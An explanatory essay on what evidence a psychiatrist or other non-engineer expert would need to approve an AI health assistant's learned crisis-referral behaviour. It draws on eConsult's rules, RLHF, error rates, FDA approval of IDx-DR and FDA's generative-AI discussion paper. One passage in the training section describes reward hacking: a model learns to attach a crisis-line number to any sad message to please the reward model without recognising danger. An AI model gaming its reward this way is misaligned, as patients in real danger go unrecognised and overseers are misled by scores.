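# What evidence would let a non-engineer domain expert approve a learned safety behavior

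## What the expert is asked to approve

AI models learn much of their behavior in training, including behavior intended to keep people safe. When a chatbot answers a message about an overdose with the number of a crisis line, it usually does so because training made that reply likely, not because a programmer wrote a rule for it. This is a learned safety behavior. Before a health service uses one with patients, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. The obvious person to ask is a domain expert, someone who is qualified in the field where the harm would occur, such as a clinician or a lawyer, and who does not build AI systems. The expert approves the behavior with a sign-off, which is a record of who approved which behavior, for what use and on what evidence.

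Suppose a health service offers patients an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of text-generating AI behind ChatGPT. Patients describe their symptoms in their own words and get advice. If a patient describes an emergency or an intention to end their life, the assistant must direct them to human help, such as an ambulance, a crisis line or a clinician on call. The service asks a psychiatrist to approve this behavior.

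The assistant is imaginary, but the situation is common. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

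### A rule that a clinician can read

Software did this job before language models, and clinicians could check it line by line. Perring's *Thoughts of suicide and self-harm* describes the rule that eConsult, a British platform for written consultations with a family doctor, began using in March 2021. The software searches the patient's opening answer for any of 39 synonyms for suicide and self-harm. Its mental-health questionnaires also ask whether the patient has had thoughts of suicide, self-harm or hurting someone else in the last few days. If the software finds a trigger word or the patient answers "yes", it asks a further question, and a "yes" to that question stops the consultation.

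A psychiatrist can read this in a minute and object to any part of it. eConsult's clinicians did object to an earlier version, which stopped the consultation as soon as a patient admitted to such thoughts. That rule was also easy to read, but its failure became clear only from the data logs, which showed patients going back and changing their answers from "yes" to "no", probably so that the form would reach their doctor. With advice from a psychiatrist and a medico-legal adviser, the clinicians changed the rule so that a plan would end a consultation but thoughts alone would not.

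England's urgent-care phone line applies the same principle nationally. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* describes a set of linked questions that call handlers without clinical qualifications ask callers, starting with life-threatening symptoms. Paramedics, nurses and doctors write the questions. Senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges independently scrutinize them, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. NHS Pathways publishes changes to the rules. In its release note of 30 March, for instance, NHS Pathways (2026) told users that any vaginal bleeding after 20 weeks of pregnancy now brings at least a Category 2 ambulance, so an obstetrician who disagrees can dispute that specific rule.

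### How a model learns the same behavior

A language model contains no such line. It is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over an enormous body of text.

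The early result is fluent and of little use as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model at this stage that had to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then ran on into governors, senators, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, which Lambert sets out in three steps. For the health assistant they would look like this:

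1. Examples. Developers collect messages from users in distress together with good replies, and training shifts the weights until the model's own replies resemble them.
2. Ratings. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score that predicts what the raters would have preferred.
3. Reward. The assistant produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

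The score only approximates what the developers want, and Lambert warns that training can optimize it too far. If raters tend to favor replies that mention a crisis line, the model may learn to score well by adding the number whenever a message is sad, without learning to recognize danger.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies and used them both to train the model and to measure it. It also had more than 170 clinicians write ideal responses, rate the model's answers or advise on the approach. A psychiatrist who reads the guides learns what OpenAI wanted the model to do, but not how the model will reply to a patient.

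Reading the software would not help much either. The code that trains and runs the network describes arithmetic, which is the same whether the model is writing a sonnet or answering a question about an overdose. The weights determine the behavior, but Llama 3.1 405B, the model in Lambert's example, has 405 billion of them, and nobody can point to the ones that amount to "refer the patient if there is a plan". As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers can use a model's internal activity to recover part of what it has learned, but their methods have so far produced nothing like a complete rule that a clinician could check.

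### Three claims under one signature

An expert can judge much of a hand-written rule by reading it, but approving a learned behavior means accepting three claims that need different evidence. The first, rightness, is that the specified behavior is correct for this user. The second, coverage, is that the model actually behaves this way throughout its intended use, a term from medical-device approval for a product's users, patients, setting and purpose. The third, durability, is that the model will continue to behave this way after release and after updates.

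The domain expert is qualified to judge whether the behavior is right. eConsult's clinicians, for example, had to decide whether someone with a passing wish to be dead should get the same reply as someone who has written a suicide note and chosen a date. Engineering skill could not have settled that question. Clinicians do not always agree on the answer (those who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time), but their profession has ways of handling such disagreements.

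Coverage is harder, because clinical intuition about people transfers badly to models. Researchers at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they meant to hurt themselves. A psychiatrist would expect an assistant that reacts to vague low mood to react more strongly to a stated plan. A model can also recognize a crisis without giving useful help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified, such as a particular crisis service. In most of those conversations the model still offered some route to a human being, but in 5.5% of them it offered none.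 Someone who read only a few of the warmer transcripts could easily miss these omissions.

The behavior also varies with the user and the operator's instructions. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, reports failures in 225 of 435 cases of indirect suicide risk (52%) when the chatbots ran without a prompt adapted to teenagers. When the simulated teenager turned down help from other people, failures to address reliance on the chatbot rose by 17.6 percentage points without that prompt and by 1.6 points with it. A psychiatrist who had tried the assistant only as a cooperative adult would have seen none of this. General health benchmarks help little, since self-harm and suicidal thoughts make up under 0.7% of the queries that *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined.

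Even a clear test result can mislead an expert who does not know how the testers produced it. The Mount Sinai team reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced this figure to 33 failures in 64 responses, which came from 16 variants of each of four written cases. They tested six other models on the basic versions of those cases. The failure rate was 17% when the models had to pick a letter from A to D, as in the original test, and 50% when they answered in free text. On an asthma case of their own, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 25 runs with letters and passed all 25 in free text. Psychiatric training does not help an expert decide which of these figures applies to the product.

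Whether a learned behavior lasts depends on decisions the expert may never hear about. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same families. The share of psychiatric emergencies caught rose by 7.1 points in Claude Sonnet and 4.2 in Grok, stayed level in GPT-5 and fell by 3.6 in Gemini Pro. The test had 28 emergencies, so a 3.6-point drop is a single case and may mean nothing. Still, newer models were not reliably safer, and no release note could have listed the difference the way NHS Pathways lists a change to its questions. When the researchers returned in August to repeat some of the March trials, the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. An assistant that relied on either model through that service would by then have been running on a different one.

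The expert relies on the people who build and test the system to assess coverage and durability, and they need the expert's help in turn. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts supplied example conversations. They also helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot, but struggled because they knew little about AI. When expert time ran short, the developers extended the data artificially and used language models as judges.

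### Two kinds of error

The assistant can go wrong by missing someone in danger (a false negative) or by sending someone to emergency help who does not need it (a false positive). Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations, and the user is in danger in 20 of them.

| | Assistant sends user to human help | Assistant does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in danger | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
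| User not in danger | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |

Sensitivity is the share of people in danger that the assistant catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone, here 931 of 980, or 95%.

Even with both figures this good, most emergency referrals would go to people who are not in danger, because danger is rare in ordinary use. If 0.15% of users are in danger, as OpenAI estimates, 100,000 users include 150 such people. At the same rates, the assistant catches 135 of them, misses 15 and sends roughly 5,000 others to emergency help, so about one referral in 38 goes to a person in danger. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection system by comparing it to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

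Weilnhammer and colleagues measured both errors. They gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, each as a single message with all the relevant facts. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, a sensitivity of about 94%, each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They rated their confidence as high in all 23, so their confidence ratings did not help identify the misses. They also assigned too much urgency to 54% of the routine cases and 80% of those that needed an assessment within a week.

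Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. However, the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the line between one urgency level and the next. The psychiatrist should decide where that line belongs, because the choice depends on how many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to catch one emergency. Too many unnecessary referrals waste emergency services' time and may teach users what not to type, as eConsult's early rule seems to have done. Testers should find out where a given model draws the line and how many cases they need before they can trust a percentage.

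### What a complete sign-off states

A psychiatrist who signs the statement "the assistant handles emergencies safely" is committed to all three claims, even though the statement defines none of them precisely. A usable sign-off has six parts. The health assistant entries below are illustrative, and a real service would have to justify its own numbers.

| Part | Entry for the health assistant |
|---|---|
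| Behavior | When a user describes an emergency or an intention to end their life, the reply opens by directing them to emergency services or a crisis line that operates where they live. |
| Scope | Adults who write in English about their own health, in the service's own app. |
| Acceptable failure rate | Sensitivity of at least 98% and specificity of at least 95%, on a test that the sign-off names. |
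| Evidence | Test results with dates, the model version, the operator's instructions to the model and the name of whoever ran the tests. |
| Remaining risk | Users who only hint at danger, users who refuse help, and very long conversations. |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or any change to the model or its instructions, whichever comes first. |

The psychiatrist can write the entries for behavior and acceptable failure rate from professional knowledge, and can judge whether the scope matches the patients the service will have. Someone else has to supply the evidence and say when the sign-off has expired. The two have to write the entry for remaining risk together, since a tester can report that the model does worse when users refuse help, and the psychiatrist can say how often patients in crisis refuse it.

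Health software already has a form for such a record. NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2020), for a standard that connects clinical decision systems, lists the clinical safety officer's name, a date and a version number. For ordinary software, one version number identifies what the officer approved. The health assistant would need at least two, one for the model and one for the operator's instructions, because a change to either can alter what a suicidal user reads.

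## How machine-learning medical software is approved

For years, regulators have approved medical software whose inner workings nobody can read. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025, more than three quarters of them in radiology. The company states what its device is for, and the FDA judges whether the evidence supports that statement. The FDA does not need to know why the model gives a particular answer.

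### Intended use, risk class and route

The statement of intended use comes first, because it determines what the company has to show. A language model that suggests recipes needs no permission from FDA. The same model would need it if a company sold it to patients to adjust their insulin. FDA also sorts devices into three risk classes, from class I (low risk, such as a tongue depressor) to class III (high risk, such as a pacemaker). The risk and novelty of a device largely decide which of three routes it takes to market:

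- 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the law. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.
- De Novo classification, for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk. No predicate exists, so the company has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later devices can then use it as their predicate.
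- Premarket approval, for high-risk devices. This route demands the most evidence, usually including clinical trials.

Of the 691 AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 took De Novo and three went through premarket approval. The 510(k) route makes sense for a scan reader that does what an older one did. But Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that a device can be cleared based on its similarity to an earlier device, called a predicate, that nobody tested thoroughly either.

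FDA has already cleared at least one product with a language model through this route. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes UpDoc, which follows up with patients between visits and was cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model conducts the conversation, but the product follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it. A health service could build its assistant the same way and use a written rule, like eConsult's, to decide when to send a patient to human help. The psychiatrist could read that rule, but a learned component would still have to detect suicidal intent in the patient's own words before the rule could apply.

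Before a company runs a clinical study for FDA, it commits to endpoints (the measurements that will decide whether the study succeeded) and to the values they must reach. Otherwise it could wait for the results and pick whichever measure came out well. After authorization, the device's labeling lists the patients it is for. A clinician who uses the device on anyone else can't rely on the evidence FDA reviewed.

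### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR checks photographs taken at the family doctor's practice for diabetic retinopathy and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The disease damages the retina and is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Regular eye examinations catch it while doctors can still treat it, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have them as often as recommended. The FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

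Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the main study behind that decision. Between January and July 2017 they enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care practices across the United States. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the investigators excluded people who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, operated the system after four hours of training. They took four pictures per patient with a specified camera, and the software flagged any that were too poor to use. It then gave one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality.

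To check IDx-DR's output, a certified photographer took a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing IDx-DR's results. IDx, the company behind the system, paid for the trial and discussed the endpoints with the FDA beforehand. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

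The investigators had fixed two figures in advance for each measure, a floor that the trial had to rule out and a higher target.

| | Floor | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 556 of 621 |

(The results differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the team's decision, midway through, to recruit more patients with high blood sugar so as to find enough disease.)

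A clinician could easily read too much into the investigators' report that the system's sensitivity exceeded 85%. Their best estimate is above 85%, but the confidence interval begins at 81.8%, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75% but not one of 83%. The specificity result is stronger because its whole confidence interval lies above the target.

The team also checked whether missing results could have made the system look more accurate than it was. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 73 had no usable comparison, 40 because the reading center's grading was incomplete and 33 because IDx-DR rejected the images. When the investigators assumed that the system had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the floor. They could calculate this worst case because they knew exactly how many results were missing, which is seldom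 known for conversations with a chatbot.

A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images, about ten points higher than in the practices. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a tougher reference standard, novice photographers and a less selected group of patients. If FDA had relied on the laboratory figure, it would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, when it missed about 13% in the practices. The system caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of the cases it missed were less dangerous.

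### Why the method suited IDx-DR

The three claims in a sign-off (rightness, coverage and durability) were unusually easy to settle for this system. Professional guidelines already recommended that people with more than mild retinopathy see a specialist, so the system's cut-off was right by a standard eye doctors had set long before. Coverage was manageable because the input was always four photographs from one type of camera and the output was a yes or a no, which the investigators could check against the reading center's grade. FDA also limited the authorization to adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Durability was easy to settle because FDA authorized the locked version of the software from the trial.

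The opacity of IDx-DR hardly mattered to its approval. The software is less opaque than a language model, because it has separate detectors for the types of damage that eye doctors look for and another algorithm that combines their outputs. This design may make small changes in an image less likely to cause errors. But the trial would have yielded the same sensitivity and specificity if nobody had known about the detectors.

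IDx-DR checks for only one disease, while an eye specialist looking at the same retina might notice others. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. The authorization does not cover glaucoma, so these six cases do not count as errors, but a patient who hears "not detected" may not understand that the result applies to only one disease.

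The health assistant has none of these advantages. Patients can type anything into it, and it has no equivalent of the image-quality check that let IDx-DR decline to answer when the input was poor. It cannot exclude people with symptoms, because it is meant for them. The psychiatrist also has no reading center to consult. Clinicians can photograph a retina again with better equipment, but nobody can go back and establish whether a stranger who typed "I can't do this anymore" meant to die. Expert judgment therefore has to replace the reference standard, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time.

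### How much evidence most devices have

Few AI devices have had a trial like this one, though some later retinopathy systems have. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing product in more than 1,200 patients. But when Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of all 1,357 devices, they found them for 34, or 2.5%. Twelve devices had posted results, and only three had a trial whose main endpoint was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or ability to function. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

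These counts are probably too low, because the researchers found registered trials by following links on FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial that wasn't linked. They also set a demanding standard by classing sensitivity and specificity as surrogate endpoints, so the IDx-DR trial would not count as evidence about patients' outcomes. That trial showed that the system agrees with expert graders, but preventing blindness also depends on patients keeping their appointments with the specialist. Similarly, a chatbot can give out a crisis line's number and the user may still not call it.

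Public records often omit basic facts about these devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found sample sizes for 323 of the 691 devices it reviewed, with a median sample of 300, and demographic details for 31. Six devices had a randomized trial. Companies may have given FDA more information than it published, but a hospital clinician deciding whether to use a device sees only what is public.

Does thin evidence lead to worse devices? Recalls offer a rough answer. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) identified recalls of 43 of 903 AI devices, a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analyzed the same devices further:

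| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the threefold difference may come from other features of the devices. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such features, devices with no information about a clinical study had a 39% higher risk of recall, with a 95% credible interval from 16% lower to about 250% higher. The data are therefore consistent with a large effect or none. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in a different sample in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite their finding that 6% of 950 devices had recalls, with nearly half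 of the recalls occurring within a year of clearance.

The reasons for the recalls help identify what to test. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most common problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected. Tests on stored images cannot reveal this problem, but the IDx-DR investigators could have seen it because they had beginners use the system.

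In January 2025 FDA issued draft guidance on what applications for AI devices should contain and how companies should manage these devices over their lifetime. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, which covers documents that FDA intends to publish if resources permit. So the guidance was still a draft when that fiscal year began in October 2025, and FDA had promised no date for the final version. Companies relying on the draft should check whether it has been replaced.

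### FDA's ideas for generative AI

FDA usually relies on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA concedes generative AI may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this to be practical. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, explores what might replace this approach.

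The document is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not draft or final guidance. FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations about evidence for future applications. A company that followed every suggestion in it would have no assurance of authorization. FDA also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation, and final rules could be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years after that.

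#### Two axes of risk

FDA would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. The levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information that points to no particular action (such as a heart-risk score), recommending a specific action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. According to Innolitics, FDA's examples include advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy, which ranks low, and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, which ranks high. A system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

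The health assistant would rank near the severe end for harm. It would rank second of four positions on independence, because it tells the patient to call an ambulance but does not call one. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not change this, since FDA would judge the substance of the advice. FDA would also consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. It may treat products for patients as riskier than products for clinicians, on the grounds that patients are less able to spot a bad answer. FDA would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, so an assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would also fail.

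Covington notes that FDA does not say how a position on the two axes translates into risk classes I to III, how much evidence each position would require, or which functions count as medical devices.

#### Benchmarking

Before a product reached patients, FDA would want it to pass a set of standard tests, which the agency calls benchmarking. *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm WSGR, describes three basic domains: safety (avoiding dangerous behavior), clinical proficiency (doing the job), and generalizability (doing it in all the conditions the product will encounter). A fourth domain applies only to agentic products, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Innolitics lists the ten elements within these domains. The examples for the health assistant are illustrative.

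| Domain | Element | A possible test of the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | A user reveals a plan to die only in the eighth message. |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user pleads with the assistant to act as a therapist and keep a secret. |
| Safety | Knowing when it is unsure | A message could be a joke or a threat. |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A user has taken a number of tablets that sounds harmless and is not. |
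| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | A user says "I want it to stop" without saying what. |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | A user gives a weight and an overdose in mixed units. |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A frightened user reads at the level of a ten-year-old. |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Testers send the same message 50 times, then reword it. |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Users write in different dialects or describe distress in different idioms. |
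| Agentic | Safe action | The assistant tries to book a crisis appointment and the booking system fails. |

A psychiatrist could improve most of these tests and would probably think of better ones. FDA would apply them to the finished product, with its instructions, filters and screens, rather than to the underlying language model alone. *SAFE-Teen* found that a different prompt changed how often the same chatbots failed, which is a good reason to test the whole product. For the same reason, the psychiatrist would learn little about the assistant from a developer's published scores for its model.

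FDA suggests that companies set their methods and pass marks in advance, base their scoring on guidelines or expert validation, and use judges who are independent of both the company and the model's developer. It acknowledges that published test questions become less useful over time, because they may end up in a model's training data or become too easy to separate good products from bad ones. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says FDA is considering whether outside bodies could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment.

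#### Clinical confirmation

Passing these tests would not show how a product works with real patients, so FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, which the health assistant might go through as follows, from the least rigorous to the most:

1. Retrospective evaluation. The company runs the assistant on messages that real patients sent in the past.
2. Shadow deployment. The assistant receives live messages and writes replies that nobody acts on, while the existing service answers the patients.
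3. Standardized patients. Trained actors play people in crisis.
4. Clinician adjudication. Clinicians judge how the assistant handled real cases, with or without knowing which replies came from it.
5. A prospective study. Patients use the assistant, and investigators follow what happens to them, in some cases after assigning them at random to the assistant or to another service.

For this assistant, a more rigorous test is not always a more useful one. Old messages and shadow deployment use real patients' words, but those patients were answering someone else. A tester can therefore score the assistant's first reply but can't learn what it would do if the patient rejected its advice. An actor can reject the advice repeatedly, although an actor who has learned a part may be easier to understand than a person in despair. Only a prospective study can show whether people who are given a crisis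 line's number use it.

A prospective study would also have to be very large. The IDx-DR investigators calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease, and nearly a quarter of the patients they analyzed had it. If 0.15% of the assistant's users are in danger, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, a study would need about 100,000 ordinary users to include 149 such people. FDA says not every product will need a prospective study, and it asks the public how to choose sample sizes. A service could mainly study people at higher risk, as the IDx-DR team did, but it would then learn less about false alarms among everyone else.

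#### The choice of comparator

The pass mark also depends on what the product is compared with. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes a passage in which FDA mentions a reference standard, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and "a median clinician in practice". WSGR says FDA is also asking about the care a patient would get without the device, which may come after a long wait or not at all.

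In the IDx-DR trial, the system found about 87% of the cases that the reading center identified. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes in the ordinary way found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a comparable standard. The system looks adequate when judged against the reading center and excellent when compared with those ophthalmologists, although comparisons across studies with different patients are shaky.

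A psychiatrist should help choose what the health assistant is compared against. A panel of crisis specialists is a higher standard than a busy family doctor. At 2 a.m. the realistic alternative may be a search engine, and almost any assistant that reliably gave out the right phone number would beat it. But a search engine is too low a standard if the same assistant also serves people at noon who would otherwise have called their doctor.

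### The comparison with licensing a physician

FDA says that clinical credentialing inspired its approach. A medical school can't test a student on every patient she will meet, so it tests her on a sample, watches her work under supervision and infers that she will cope with the rest. Nobody can test a chatbot on every possible message either, so FDA is considering whether a similar inference could work for devices.

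Inferring a person's competence from an exam relies on many assumptions that no examiner checks. An examiner who hears a candidate explain how to manage a patient with a detailed suicide plan doesn't need to ask whether she can manage a patient with vaguer thoughts, or whether she would give the same answer on another day. People who have one ability tend to have related ones, but a model may not, as ChatGPT Health's uneven crisis alerts showed. A doctor who recognized a crisis would also be very unlikely to leave out the next step toward help, which models in *DistressBench* often omitted.

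The format of a question also matters less for a doctor than for a model. In the asthma test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, one model's result on a single case flipped with the answer format, which would be hard to explain in a human candidate. An examiner also assumes that a candidate has not memorized the exam questions, while a model may have been trained on published ones. A doctor often recognizes when a case is beyond her ability and asks a colleague, but the chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested gave no warning when they missed an emergency.

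FDA seems aware of much of this. Its elements include consistency under rewording and the ability to recognize uncertainty, which a licensing board has little reason to test so directly. They would make the exam fit models better but resemble the doctors' exam less. They would not address changes made after a model passes. A newly qualified doctor stays much the same over a few months, but a developer can replace a model overnight, which is why FDA also discusses monitoring and change control.

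A blind spot in a model, such as one about how teenagers talk about suicide, also affects every service that uses the model at once. A doctor with the same blind spot puts only her own patients at risk, and colleagues may notice it. A pass mark that is tolerable for one physician among thousands may therefore be too low for a product with millions of users.

In some ways a model is easier to examine than a doctor. Testers can give it 10,000 cases in an afternoon, including emergencies so rare that a trainee might never see one. They can repeat a case until they know how often the answer varies, then change a single detail and try again. An exam for a model should therefore be far larger than one for a doctor, since testers must check directly much of what examiners take for granted in people. Even then, the results support conclusions only about the kinds of conversation the exam sampled.

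### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) says in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but says that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on them. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk. It also objects to treating a product as riskier merely because patients use it, and thinks what matters is whether a safeguard stands between the output and a clinical decision. That argument works for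 a tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment, but less well for the health assistant, because a suicidal user at home may have nobody to review the reply.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency." It would rather have companies show how well a product performs specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care, and state where the product is unreliable. The difference is partly in wording, since FDA's elements are already fairly specific, but the wording affects what people conclude. A psychiatrist who reads that an assistant is "competent in crisis care" may assume it has abilities nobody tested. A list of tasks and error rates would make that mistake less likely.

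*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers' groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States the states license physicians, so a federal exam for something like a physician could confuse the division of labor between state and federal regulators. Companies differ over how much they need new rules. MedTech Dive quotes the head of Aidoc, an AI company, saying that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical, while the head of UpDoc praised the paper and warned that without FDA's leadership companies would face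 a patchwork of rules.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device-regulation specialist, raises the most basic objection, that FDA does not discuss how a company should write design inputs for a product whose outputs vary and whose behavior may keep changing. Design inputs are the written requirements for what a device must do, and they set the pass mark for its tests. Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. Lenz finds most of FDA's proposed methods reasonable and familiar, and regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do.

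IDx-DR's developers could start from a grading scale and a professional guideline for deciding which patients needed a specialist. For the health assistant, someone first has to write down what counts as an emergency, which replies are acceptable and how many misses are too many. Until then, if a tester reports that the assistant sent 94% of simulated emergencies to human help, neither the company nor FDA can say whether it passed.

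## Written specifications

A specification is a written statement of what a system should and should not do, and in which situations. For the psychiatrist asked to approve the health assistant, a specification is the evidence most like eConsult's rule. However, eConsult's software executes its rule, while a language model only learns from a specification in training or reads it in its instructions.

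AI developers now publish written specifications, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on how to write one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a useful test. A reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rules. "Respond to distress with care" fails this test because two psychiatrists could write opposite replies and both claim to have followed it.

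### The parts of a specification

A specification needs at least five parts before an expert can approve it. The entries below are illustrative.

| Part | Text for the health assistant |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user describes symptoms that could be life-threatening, or says that they intend to end their life, have a plan to do so or have begun to act on one. Earlier messages in the conversation count. |
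| Required action | The reply opens by directing the user to human help. This means emergency services if the symptoms could be life-threatening, or if the user has already harmed themselves or has the means at hand. Otherwise it means a crisis line that operates where they live. |
| Forbidden actions | The reply gives no information about methods or lethal doses, does not promise secrecy and does not present the assistant as a substitute for human help. This applies even under an exception. |
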